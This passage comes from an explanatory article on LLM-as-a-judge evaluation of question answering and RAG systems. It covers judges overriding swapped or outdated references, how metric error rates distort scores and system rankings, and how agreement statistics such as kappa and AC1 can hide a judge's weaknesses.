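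A judge's knowledge of the subject also matters. To fail the Polish judgments, GPT-4o would have had to recognise that an article did not exist or did not apply. A judge that lacks this knowledge may rely on what it can assess, such as style. The committee also gave 7 points out of 10 for style to both GPT-4.1 and Claude. Style doesn't explain the high marks for Bielik's text, though, because the committee criticised its language and structure too. Favouring its own family of models is a less likely explanation, because GPT-4o rated Claude's text above GPT-4.1's and, in the fire-safety study, judged its own answers more harshly than people did.

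Chae and colleagues found that false rejections mostly occurred when the reference answer was short and the tested answer was more specific. The reference can't show whether the added details are true, so a judge that tolerates them will accept some invented ones, while a stricter judge will reject some correct ones.

In the German study, answers rated 5 averaged 63 words, while those with low ratings averaged up to 113. The researchers see this as evidence that the judge penalises length, because each extra detail is another chance to find a fault. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't rule out other reasons for wrong answers being longer, such as a system failing to find the fact and writing about related things instead.

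Showing the judge the source text should help it tell true additions from invented ones. The German judge had the relevant section of the sourcebook for this purpose, but it still gave the lowest score to an answer that quoted the source sentence word for word.

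## When the judge, the reference and the retrieved text conflict

A judge prompted to compare an answer with the reference may instead grade it from its own parametric knowledge. When the reference and that knowledge agree, the verdict cannot show which the judge used. If the reference and the candidate are both "Bern", the judge returns the same verdict whether it compares them or relies on parametric knowledge of the capital of Switzerland.

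The judge's knowledge and the reference are more likely to conflict in tests of retrieval systems. Developers add retrieval to supply facts that a model lacks or has wrong, so a good test set contains references that the judge can't confirm and some that contradict what it learned. Suppose the file-sharing service raised its upload limit from 25 MB to 50 MB, but old forum posts still mention the old limit. A system that reads the current help page and answers "50 MB" matches the reference, but a judge that learned the old limit could mark it wrong.

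### Swapped references

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by giving judges deliberately wrong references. They took 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, PopQA (mostly questions about people) and SciQ (science questions), and 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how fast their answers change. They replaced each reference in two ways. A *random swap* used another answer of the same type from the same test set. For a question about the best goalkeeper, "Gianluigi Buffon" was replaced with "Joyce John II", who isn't a footballer. A *plausible swap* used a believable wrong answer generated by GPT-5, such as "Jens Lehmann" for the same question. The researchers kept only replacements that all thirteen of their judges considered wrong.

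GPT-4o wrote a full-sentence candidate to match each reference, which gave four pairings per question. A judge that follows its instructions accepts a candidate that matches the reference in the prompt and rejects one that doesn't, whatever the truth. The thirteen judges were three GPT, three Llama and seven Qwen models. The table shows how often five of them gave the right verdict on Natural Questions after random swaps, in percent:

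| Reference shown | Candidate matches | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 30B, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | accept | 94.5 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
| original | swapped | reject | 98.5 | 97.8 | 97.1 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| swapped | original | reject | 91.7 | 91.8 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 83.6 |
| swapped | swapped | accept | 26.8 | 50.3 | 98.7 | 50.6 | 98.2 |

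Averaged over the two pairings for each reference, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% with the original references to 59.3% with the swapped ones. Most of the drop is in the last row, where GPT-4o rejected 73% of the answers that matched the reference in its prompt. These answers generally repeat the reference, so a containment match would have accepted nearly all of them.

The size of the loss depends on how strange the new reference is. With plausible swaps, GPT-4o lost 13.0 points on Natural Questions instead of 37.3. The loss also varies with the subject and the model. On SciQ, random swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

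### Why judges depart from the reference

Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' parametric knowledge. Judges lost more accuracy when the swapped reference was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson for the lead in *The Elephant Man*, than when it was an obscure one. They lost little on questions whose answers change quickly, where a model has less reason to be sure of its own answer. The researchers also read 50 cases that GPT-4o graded correctly at first but incorrectly when asked to reason before grading. In all 50, GPT-4o used outside knowledge to override the reference. In one, it wrote that Mowgli's main enemy should be Shere Khan and rejected an answer that matched the swapped reference, "Bing Russell".

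In another test, the researchers replaced the original reference with the judge's own answer on questions where the two differed. The loss nearly disappeared, and they conclude that judges grade reliably when the reference agrees with the judges' own knowledge.

That conclusion is reasonable, but disagreement alone doesn't seem to make a judge abandon a reference. In this test, the *original* reference contradicted the judge's own answer, yet the judge graded about as well against it as against its own answer. Some of the disagreements were mild, as with "separationism" and "secularism" for the separation of church and state. The large losses probably occur only when the judge is confident that the reference is wrong.

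### Is this a lasting limitation?

Lee and colleagues call the problem a fundamental limitation of model judges, because neither larger models nor better prompts removed it. The evidence for that claim is mixed. Among judges that answer immediately, the larger ones were no better, and Qwen3 30B lost more than Qwen3 4B on Natural Questions. But judges trained to reason before answering did much better. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B lost 7.2 points, compared with 28.9 for the ordinary version, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four test sets, with either kind of swap.

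The researchers tried their prompt changes only on GPT-4o. Telling it to use only the reference, even where the reference contradicted its own knowledge, reduced its loss on Natural Questions from 37.3 points to 22.5. Asking it to reason step by step helped with plausible swaps, but after random swaps it increased the loss on three of the four datasets, including from 48.7 points to 66.2 on SciQ. The grading template also mattered, and with the short prompt from Kamalloo's study, GPT-4o lost 74.3 points on SciQ.

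The results therefore show a serious weakness in judges that answer immediately, which developers still use because they are cheap. The weakness is much smaller in stronger reasoning models. GPT-5 was released in August 2025, and newer judges may do better still.

The errors that remain in reasoning judges are false acceptances. GPT-5 accepted the original answer when the reference had been swapped in 7.4% of cases, the reasoning version of Qwen3 30B in 16.4%, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B in 29.3%. False acceptances raise a system's score, while GPT-4o's false rejections lower it, so changing the judge could change the direction of the bias as well as its size.

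*Judges Follow the Reference* (October 2026) tested four judges, including the newer Qwen3.8 27B, and found that they did follow altered references. The judges checked the arguments an AI agent passes to a tool, which are the values it fills in when it calls a program. The researchers replaced the correct value in each reference text with a wrong one and changed nothing else. On two benchmarks, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points, and their acceptance of wrong values rose by 20 to 58.

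The two studies are compatible. The right value for a tool argument depends on what happened earlier in the task, so general knowledge rarely gives the judge a reason to doubt the reference. This resembles Lee's finding on fast-changing facts. Questions about a firm's manuals and order records are probably more like the tool arguments than the Mowgli example, unless the firm's rules differ from usual practice.

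### Wrong, outdated and incomplete references

A judge that follows its reference will repeat the reference's mistakes. Ho and colleagues dropped some questions because the reference was wrong, and on those a judge would have been right to override it. But a judge that overrides a mistaken reference about Mexico's largest ethnic group may also override an accurate one about an unusual company policy.

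Outdated references do particular harm in tests of retrieval, because they penalize the systems that find current information. Suppose that a test has 100 questions and that 10 of the references have gone out of date. System A searches current pages and system B searches old ones:

| System | Correct on the 90 questions with current references | Answers to the other 10 | True score | Score against the references |
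|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 8 current, 2 wrong | 80% | 72% |
| B | 72 | 8 outdated, 2 wrong | 72% | 80% |

The figures are invented, but they show that a small share of outdated references can reverse a ranking, whether the scorer is exact match or a judge that follows its reference. A judge could credit system A's answers only if it knew the newer fact and overrode the reference. Lee's judges were least likely to do that on questions whose answers change quickly, which are also the questions whose references go out of date soonest. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini lost credit for current answers, which suggests that the problem is common in practice. Adding a date to the question, as in "What was the upload limit in March 2026?", would keep the reference true, but the test would then measure whether a system can find old pages.

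A reference can also be accurate but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges given only the reference make mistakes when it leaves out relevant facts. On 624 answers, a yes-or-no judge wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the reference was incomplete. The paper also identifies 26 answers in Wang and colleagues' EVOUNA collection that annotators judged factually correct but the reference-based labels marked wrong. It recommends trusting an answer that matches the reference, and checking independent facts when the reference doesn't establish whether the answer is correct.

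The problem is larger when many different answers would be good. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on JudgeBench, whose questions mostly have one checkable answer, and on a second benchmark, where many questions don't. On JudgeBench, eleven of fourteen fast judges, which return a verdict without reasoning, reached 90% to 93% accuracy with a reference, about the same as much larger reasoning models. On the second benchmark, eleven of the fourteen were less accurate with a reference than with a checklist. One small judge was 28% accurate with a reference and 50% accurate with a checklist on a set of tasks about following precise instructions.

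Historical research has many questions of this kind. In *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic*, Pellet, Perez and Puren (2026) built a test set of 1,782 questions about French politics from parliamentary debates of 1887 and reports in two newspapers, the monarchist *Le Gaulois* and the left-wing *L'Intransigeant*. A model wrote the questions and a historian validated them. One question is how the press criticized the way university chairs were created, and how this contrasts with the education minister's arguments in parliament. Two historians could answer it well while choosing different criticisms and different passages from the debate. A judge with a single reference answer would have to decide whether the second historian had missed something or simply made another choice, and the reference doesn't show which.

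### Judging without a reference

A developer can avoid problems with references by leaving them out, but the judge then has to know or work out the correct answer itself. *No Free Labels* (2025) tested this on 160 business and finance questions, for which experts had written reference answers, and on difficult questions from an existing benchmark. The experts graded 1,200 responses. Without a reference, judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions that the judges could answer correctly themselves. Giving the judges the experts' answers largely solved the problem.

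A simple model shows why this is worse for retrieval systems than for general chatbots. Let k be the share of questions that the judge can answer, assume that it grades those perfectly, and let L be the probability that it accepts an answer when it doesn't know. Then

share of wrong answers accepted = (1 − k) × L

If L is 0.8, a judge that can answer 70% of the questions on its own (k = 0.7) accepts 24% of the wrong answers. On a firm's private manuals, where k is close to zero, the same judge accepts nearly 80% of them.

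*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) reports that, in tests across three languages, judges gave too much credit to wrong answers when they had no reference. The researchers first measured how much each judge knew about the task, then had it grade answers with and without a reference, varying the reference's position in the prompt. In the most extreme case, adding the reference reversed 85% of the correct/incorrect verdicts. On a subset that people had also graded, the changed verdicts generally agreed with the human ones. The researchers recommend grading a sample with references before trusting a judge without them.

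Scores on a scale have a related weakness. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had twelve judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts, one response at a time. The ratings changed between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses look good when a judge has nothing to compare them with. Such ratings do a poor job of separating good systems from mediocre ones.

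A reference answer helps a weak judge a great deal but doesn't make it accurate. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested small judges on 4,530 numerical answers about perovskite solar cells, of which only 20.4% were correct. Without the reference answers, neither of two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. With them, the smaller model, Qwen3 8B, accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of the correct ones. Because almost 80% of the answers were wrong, the false acceptances added about 13.5 points to the score and the false rejections removed only 1.5, which raised the reported accuracy to 32.5%.

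A judge can grade answers to questions that it would get wrong itself. In *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) used three models both to answer questions and to judge the answers against references. Human graders found that Mistral 7B answered only 63% of 100 TriviaQA questions correctly. Still, the three models' majority verdict was within three points of the human score for each system on that set. On TruthfulQA, the majority verdict was two to seven points below the human score. Badshah and Sajjad attribute this gap to the difficulty of the questions. Another possible cause is that TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, so its references are more likely to contradict what a judge learned.

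### Showing the judge the source

The other option is to show the judge the text that the answer came from. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared these kinds of evidence with the same judge and an otherwise identical prompt. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faulty answers that a judge flags and the share of sound answers that it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges deciding whether a document supported a claim scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. A reference also helped on questions with a single correct answer.

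On news summaries, giving the judge a reference summary either didn't help or made it less accurate. A judge given only a correct reference summary scored 0.552, against 0.565 with no evidence. Adding that summary to the original article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. Precision here is the share of the judge's complaints that point to a real error. A good summary leaves out most of an article, so two good summaries can contain different facts, and a judge may treat each difference as a fault. Most of the paper's quantitative predictions failed, but these results were measured directly and don't depend on the theory behind the predictions.

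A judge can detect some errors only by reading the retrieved passages. In an example that the paper takes from RAGTruth, a collection of RAG answers with errors marked by people, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this reply, which looks sensibly cautious, found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. In a test on the same collection, the strongest of three judges scored lower without the passages than a mid-priced one did with them.

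The judge needs the text that the system used. On the news summaries, giving the judge a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free summary. The same problem could arise if a developer gives the judge the test set's official passage when the retriever found the answer on another page.

Long sources are a manageable problem for judges. Showing a judge several debates from *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* for every answer would be expensive, since they average more than 4,400 tokens and the longest has nearly 63,000. But Kumar and colleagues found that a judge shown only the 11% of a source most relevant to the answer kept 98% of its ability to find errors. Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by only two to five points.

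If a judge is given both the source and the reference, the two can contradict each other, so the prompt has to specify which one counts. Suppose the service has since raised its upload limit to 100 MB, the test set still has "50 MB", and the system answers "100 MB" from the current help page. Without that instruction, the judge may accept or reject the answer.

Asking for two separate verdicts, one on agreement with the reference and one on support in the retrieved text, avoids that choice. It also helps a developer locate errors. When the passages support an answer but the reference contradicts it, either the page or the reference is usually wrong, and a person can often find out which by opening the page. Two verdicts still miss a wrong answer when the page and the reference are out of date in the same way.

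## How the choice of metric changes comparisons between systems

Developers mostly use test scores to compare one system with another, or a new version with the old one. The choice of metric affects the level of a score. For example, the same answers can earn 42% from a rule and 64% from a judge. The choice can also change which system ranks first, and sometimes it reverses a trend, so that a system seems to get worse while it is improving. A metric that is often wrong can still rank systems correctly if it is wrong about equally often on each.

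### How errors add up to a score

Suppose that a system's true accuracy is p, that a metric accepts a share s of the correct answers, and that it rejects a share c of the wrong ones. The false rejection rate is then 1 − s, and the false acceptance rate is 1 − c. Out of all answers, the metric accepts s × p that are correct and (1 − c) × (1 − p) that are wrong, so:

observed score = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

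A strict rule and a judge might give the scores below to a system that is right 60% of the time. The values of s and c are invented.

| Metric | s | c | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.70 | 0.99 | 42.0% | 0.4% | 42.4% |
| Judge | 0.96 | 0.85 | 57.6% | 6.0% | 63.6% |

The rule's score is 17.6 points too low. The judge's score is only 3.6 points too high, because the judge wrongly accepts 6.0% of all answers and wrongly rejects 2.4%, and these errors partly cancel out.

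A judge that accepts 96% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones would give 31.2% to a system that is right 20% of the time, and 87.9% to one that is right 90% of the time. The judge overstates the weaker system's accuracy because that system produces many more wrong answers for it to accept. The true accuracy can be calculated from the judge's score, but only if somebody has measured both acceptance rates.

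### When the metric makes the same errors on both systems

If s and c are the same for two systems, A and B, the formula shows what happens to the difference between them. Collecting the terms that contain p gives:

observed score = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1) × p

The first part is the same for both systems, so it drops out when we subtract one score from the other:

observed gap = (s + c − 1) × (true accuracy of A − true accuracy of B)

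The order therefore holds whenever s + c is greater than 1, which only requires the metric to accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. If s + c equals 1, every system gets the same score.

Both metrics shrink the gap between the systems, though. If A is right 60% of the time and B 50%, the rule in the table gives them 42.4% and 35.5%, a gap of 6.9 points instead of 10. The judge gives them 63.6% and 55.5%, a gap of 8.1 points. The number of questions needed to distinguish a gap from chance is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the rule would need about twice as many questions as perfect grading, and the judge about one and a half times as many.

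Equal errors are most likely when the systems write similar answers, as they probably did in a comparison by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They developed a way to adjust how a language model uses retrieved documents without retraining the model, and called it RAG-GD. It predicts the right adjustment from three worked examples. They compared it with four alternatives on seven question sets, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same five documents per question throughout. Three of the alternatives use an *adapter*, a small set of extra trained weights. The judge was a larger model of the same family, and all scores are in percent:

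| Method | Exact match | Token F1 | Judge | Judge minus exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 32.61 | 40.60 | 41.25 | 8.64 |
| Fixed adapter | 34.16 | 42.54 | 43.88 | 9.72 |
| Adapter predicted by an earlier method | 35.85 | 44.21 | 44.91 | 9.06 |
| Fixed adapter plus worked examples | 36.22 | 44.75 | 45.38 | 9.16 |
| RAG-GD | 36.71 | 45.11 | 46.04 | 9.33 |

All three metrics rank the five methods in the same order, and the judge's scores are 8.6 to 9.7 points above exact match for every method. The extra answers the judge accepted include "documentaries" for "documentary" and "health points" for "hit points or health points", which a person would probably accept too.

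RAG-GD's lead over plain retrieval grew from 4.10 points on exact match to 4.79 under the judge. This also helps to rule out the possibility that the adapters, which learned from questions with short reference answers, raised exact match only by teaching the model to phrase its answers like the references. If they had, the lead should have shrunk under the judge, which tolerates other wording. The half-point lead over the next-best method is less certain, since agreement between metrics doesn't show that the lead would survive a different sample of questions.

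These figures also show why scores from different metrics can't be compared. RAG-GD improves on plain retrieval by between 4 and 5 points on each of the three metrics, but comparing plain retrieval's exact match from one paper with RAG-GD's judge score from another would suggest an improvement of more than 13 points.

### Does conversation really make answers worse?

Some comparisons are between two conditions instead of two systems. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* asked the same 750 questions in two ways, either all at once or spread over several turns of a conversation, with each turn adding one clue. Answers were worse in conversation, by an average of 5.1 points of token F1 across ten models and seven retrieval methods. Since a model might merely phrase its answers differently in a conversation, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rescore the answers of three of the models:

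| | All at once | In conversation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 42.5 | 38.5 | 4.1 |
| Judge | 44.1 | 40.3 | 3.8 |

The two gaps differ by 0.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8, so F1's treatment of wording does not explain the loss. The gaps under the two metrics also had a correlation of 0.94 across the combinations of model, question set and retrieval method. The levels are close as well, probably because the systems had to put their final answer after a fixed marker and the researchers scored only that part.

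The choice of metric slightly changed the ranking of retrieval methods. When the model got the whole question at once, a method that searches a graph of linked names and phrases scored 47.2 on F1, and ordinary vector search scored 47.1. The judge scored vector search higher, at 49.2 to 49.0. Both differences are too small to show which method is better.

F1 and the judge disagreed most about the models that answered without documents. Conversation lowered their scores by 5.1 points under F1 but only 3.4 under the judge. When they got the whole question at once, they scored 24.7 under the judge and 25.9 under F1. A likely reason is that models guess more without documents, and F1 gives partial credit to wrong guesses that share words with the reference. For example, "March 4, 2008" earns 0.33 under F1 when the reference is "October 7, 2008", because the year matches, while a judge would normally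 give it zero.

The two metrics could still share a bias. In a conversation, a system may answer several times, and the researchers count only its best attempt. If a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, a system that gives one wrong answer gets credit 5% of the time, but one that gives three gets credit about 14% of the time. Taking the best of several partial scores inflates F1 in a similar way. The true drop in performance in conversation may therefore be larger than both measured gaps.

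### When the metric makes different errors

The order of two systems can change when s or c differs between them, and answer length is a common reason. The table gives two examples with invented figures:

| Metric | System | True accuracy | s | c | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | short answers | 60% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 48.4% |
| Exact match | full sentences | 70% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 42.3% |
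| Judge | short answers | 60% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 59.6% |
| Judge | long, detailed answers | 55% | 0.96 | 0.80 | 61.8% |

In the first pair, one system answers "50 MB" and the other answers "The upload limit is 50 MB." The second system is right more often, but exact match rejects more of its correct answers and scores it six points lower. Because exact match accepts almost no wrong answers, a system's score is close to s × p, where p is the share of its answers that are correct and s is the share of those correct answers that exact match accepts. A more accurate system with longer answers will score lower if its s is lower by a larger proportion than its p is higher.

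In the second pair, the judge recognises correct answers from both systems equally well but accepts more wrong answers from the weaker system, which writes longer answers. Accepted wrong answers add nine points to the weaker system's score and two to the stronger system's, which puts the weaker one ahead.

In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, exact match ranked zero-shot InstructGPT well below a system that copies short spans, but people scored InstructGPT higher. In the *VersionRAG* audit, all nine wrong answers that the judge accepted came from one system.

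A metric can also give different scores to systems that do the same thing. *Candidate-Constrained Retrieval-Augmented Generation for LongEval-RAG* (2026) compares several retrieval pipelines partly by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Two of the pipelines retrieved passages in effectively the same way but got different ROUGE-L scores, which the paper attributes mainly to the wording of the final answers. It recommends comparing retrieval with measures such as the precision of the retrieved passages and the share of required facts that an answer covers.

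Tuning a system against exact match rewards answers phrased like the references, while tuning it against a lenient judge rewards whatever that judge wrongly accepts, such as extra candidate answers or plausible detail. In both cases, the metric's errors then favour the tuned system, so values of s and c measured before tuning no longer apply to it.

### Long context against retrieval

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested whether retrieval is still worthwhile now that some models can read several hundred pages at once. They used questions about research papers in language processing. One system received eleven full papers, and two retrieval systems received only the three paragraphs from those papers that best matched the question. The "flat" version listed the paragraphs, and the "structured" version placed them under the titles and abstracts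 of their papers. Five leading models answered 50 questions under each condition. The researchers computed token F1 and had GPT-5 grade each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1.

Banerjee and colleagues state that the judge gave higher scores but kept the conditions in the same order. This largely holds for the 38 questions that the papers answer. For four of the five models, both metrics rank the three conditions identically, with long context first. For the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, flat retrieval scores 1.5 points higher than long context on F1, a difference of less than one answer out of 38. Three open-weight models, tested on 150 such questions, also did best with long context on both metrics.

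But across all 50 questions, the order of the conditions often changed with the metric. Long context was the best condition for one of the five models under F1 and for four under the judge. For GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.5, it was last under F1 and first under the judge.

The other 12 questions explain the difference. The papers don't contain the answers to these, so the correct response is "Unanswerable". GPT-5.5's scores show the effect, in percent:

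| Questions | F1, long context | F1, structured retrieval | Judge, long context | Judge, structured retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 answerable | 47.1 | 44.6 | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| 12 unanswerable | 8.3 | 33.3 | 8.3 | 33.3 |
| All 50 | 37.8 | 41.9 | 53.0 | 49.0 |

Both metrics give the same scores on the unanswerable questions, since a correct refusal is a single word that matches the reference exactly. Structured retrieval did better on these questions, which gives it a 6-point advantage in overall score under either metric. Long context did better on the answerable questions, but this adds only 1.9 points to its overall score under F1, compared with 10 under the judge. As a result, structured retrieval scores higher overall under F1, while long context scores higher under the judge.

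A correct refusal gets full F1, but a correct answer often gets only partial credit. If the reference is "Yes" and the system replies "Yes, they evaluate on three public datasets", F1 is 0.25. A system that often refuses therefore loses less under F1 than it should. The retrieval systems refused often, partly because they had missed the relevant paragraph. With flat retrieval, the five models refused 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% with long context.

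The judge's ranking is more convincing here because F1 favors refusals for reasons unrelated to usefulness. But the judge's scores are uncertain too, since it had the reference answers but not the papers and couldn't check the extra details in a longer reply. With 50 questions, one changed verdict can also move a score by up to two points.

### Two judges, two conclusions

Changing the judge can also alter a comparison, but does not always do so. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B used the same rubric to grade two systems that help staff resolve customer cases, one based on GPT-oss and the other on Llama. Both judges scored the GPT-oss system higher overall, and both found a statistically significant difference on long queries (p = 0.001 and 0.002).

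On short queries, the Llama judge again found a clear difference between the systems (p = 0.0005), but the GPT-4 judge did not (p = 0.65). A developer whose users mostly ask short questions would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the choice of system matters, depending on the judge. On general-purpose metrics, the Llama system scored higher for faithfulness and the GPT-oss system scored higher for answer relevance. These metrics measure different properties, so they can both be right, but a developer still has to decide which property matters more.

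### A trend that reversed

Ross and colleagues provide the clearest case of two metrics pointing in opposite directions. They wanted to know whether a model answers better when it gets several documents that contain the same fact. For each question about an invented event, they gave the model between one and five documents, having first checked that a strong model could find the answer in each document on its own. In one condition, the documents were copies of a single text. In another, they were different kinds of text, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry. These are the judge's scores on 1,900 questions, in percent:

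| Model | One document | Five copies of it | Five different documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2 | 52.5 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6 | 66.3 | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.1 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9 | 68.2 | 80.1 |

Adding different documents raised every model's score from the judge by 11 to 24 points, while adding copies did not. But exact match and token F1 gradually fell as the number of documents grew, even when the documents were different. A developer who relied on exact match would have concluded that the additional sources were harmful.

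Ross and colleagues attribute the decline to answer length. The models wrote longer answers when they had more documents, and exact match fell most for the models whose answers grew most. Token recall, which ignores extra words, rose along with the judge's scores when the documents were different.

Suppose that the judge's scores for the 8B model are accurate and that exact match accepts 60% of the model's correct answers when the model has one document, for a score of 43.6%. With five different documents, the model is right 15 percentage points more often, but by the formula, its exact match score still falls if the rule accepts fewer than 50% of its correct answers. A few extra words in some of the answers could lower the acceptance rate that much.

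The other possibility is that the judge was wrong. The paper reports no human check of the 32.0% of answers that only the judge accepted, and the judge's prompt favoured accepting doubtful answers. If the models listed more possible answers when given more documents, the judge would have accepted more of their responses even if the models were no more accurate. Token recall can't rule this out, because it doesn't penalise lists either.

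The judge rewarding longer answers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Exact match also declined when the documents were copies, which suggests that answers got longer there too, yet the judge's scores stayed roughly level. If the judge simply rewarded length, its scores should have risen.

The judge would also need to have become much more lenient to produce the 8B model's reported rise from 72.6% to 87.8%. If the model's true accuracy had stayed at 70% and the judge had accepted 96% of its correct answers throughout, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted would have had to rise from 18% to 69%. Longer answers might raise that share somewhat, but hardly that much when the prompt limited the system to the shortest correct answer.

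Ross and colleagues also ran the experiment on 252 questions selected because none of the documents contained the reference's wording. The 8B model's judged accuracy rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five different ones, which shows that the gain didn't depend on finding a document with the expected phrase. But the result depends entirely on the judge, because a model that hasn't seen the reference's wording will seldom reproduce it exactly. The rise in accuracy is probably real, but its size is uncertain until people grade enough of the accepted answers from both conditions to show whether the judge was more lenient with five documents.

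## Checking a judge against people and correcting its score

Only people can settle whether a judge was more lenient with one system than with another. In a *human audit*, people grade a sample of the answers the judge has graded, and comparing the two sets of grades shows how often the judge is wrong. The usual ways of summarizing this comparison can make a poor judge look good, but with suitable figures from the audit, a developer can correct the judge's score and give it a margin of error.

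### What measures of agreement hide

Suppose that a person and a judge grade the same 100 answers from a good system:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | 93 | 2 | 95 |
| Person rejects | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of answers on which the verdicts match, here 94%. But a judge that accepted every answer without reading it would have reached 95%. Graded scores have the same problem. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a set of summaries in which the majority score for consistency was 5 out of 5 in 89% of cases, so a rater who always answered 5 would match the majority that often.

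*Cohen's kappa* allows for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each gave verdicts at random in its usual proportions. Here it is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03, or 0.923, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923), or 0.22. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

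When nearly all answers are right, kappa depends almost entirely on the few wrong ones. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, compared an automated faithfulness metric with two annotators on 175 statements from answers about a policy brief. The metric and the annotators agreed 93.1% of the time on whether the retrieved passages supported the statement, but kappa was −0.010. The annotators' kappa with each other was 0.615. The researchers also computed *Gwet's AC1*, which has the same form as kappa but assumes less chance agreement when one verdict dominates. It was 0.926, which they describe as very strong agreement.

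That description overstates how well the judge did. The judge and the annotators seldom marked the same statements as unsupported, and a faithfulness metric is meant to find such statements. AC1 would be about 0.94 for the table above, even though the judge caught only one of the five wrong answers.

In the previous section, the judge accepted 93 of the 95 correct answers, so s is 98%, and rejected one of the five wrong ones, so c is 20%. Each rate may rest on few answers. One out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. A single value of c can also hide that a judge rejects every wrong name but accepts most incomplete answers.

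*Correlation* measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it ignores a constant difference between them. *Judge's Verdict* gives the example of a judge that scores every answer 0.3 lower than people do on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores could have a correlation of 0.95 with people's but a kappa of only 0.45.

### How closely judges match people

*Judge's Verdict* applied both correlation and kappa to 54 judges. Three trained annotators each graded 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. For 36 judges, the correlation with the annotators' average was at least 0.80, but only 27 of those also agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another (an average kappa of 0.801). The count of 27 depends on the cutoff for "about as well". The paper's cutoff is one standard deviation, calculated from just three pairs of annotators. With a cutoff of half a standard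 deviation, 18 judges would pass, and with 1.96, 33 would.

Four judges agreed with the annotators clearly better than the annotators agreed with one another. A judge can do this without being more accurate than a careful person, because each annotator makes some mistakes that the others don't, and a judge that avoids those mistakes can agree fairly well with every annotator.

A judge's kappa is therefore hard to interpret without people's kappa on the same answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judges and two reference models on several datasets. On 200 technical questions from *Judge's Verdict*, the best judge had a kappa of 0.620, and people had 0.562. On another dataset, the best judge had a higher kappa, 0.753, but people reached 0.920, so the judge still had much room to improve.

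Disagreement with a person also doesn't prove that the judge is wrong. TREC's retrieval-augmented generation track collected evidence on this in 2024, when 45 systems wrote long answers with citations. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, report how human assessors and GPT-4o judged whether each sentence had support from the first passage it cited. For 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch, and their labels on 6,742 sentences compare with GPT-4o's as follows:

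| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: no support | GPT-4o: partial support | GPT-4o: full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% |
| Partial support | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% |
| Full support | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% |

GPT-4o and the assessor gave the same label to 56% of sentences, with a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o gave a more favorable label than the assessor on 31% of sentences and a less favorable one on 13%.

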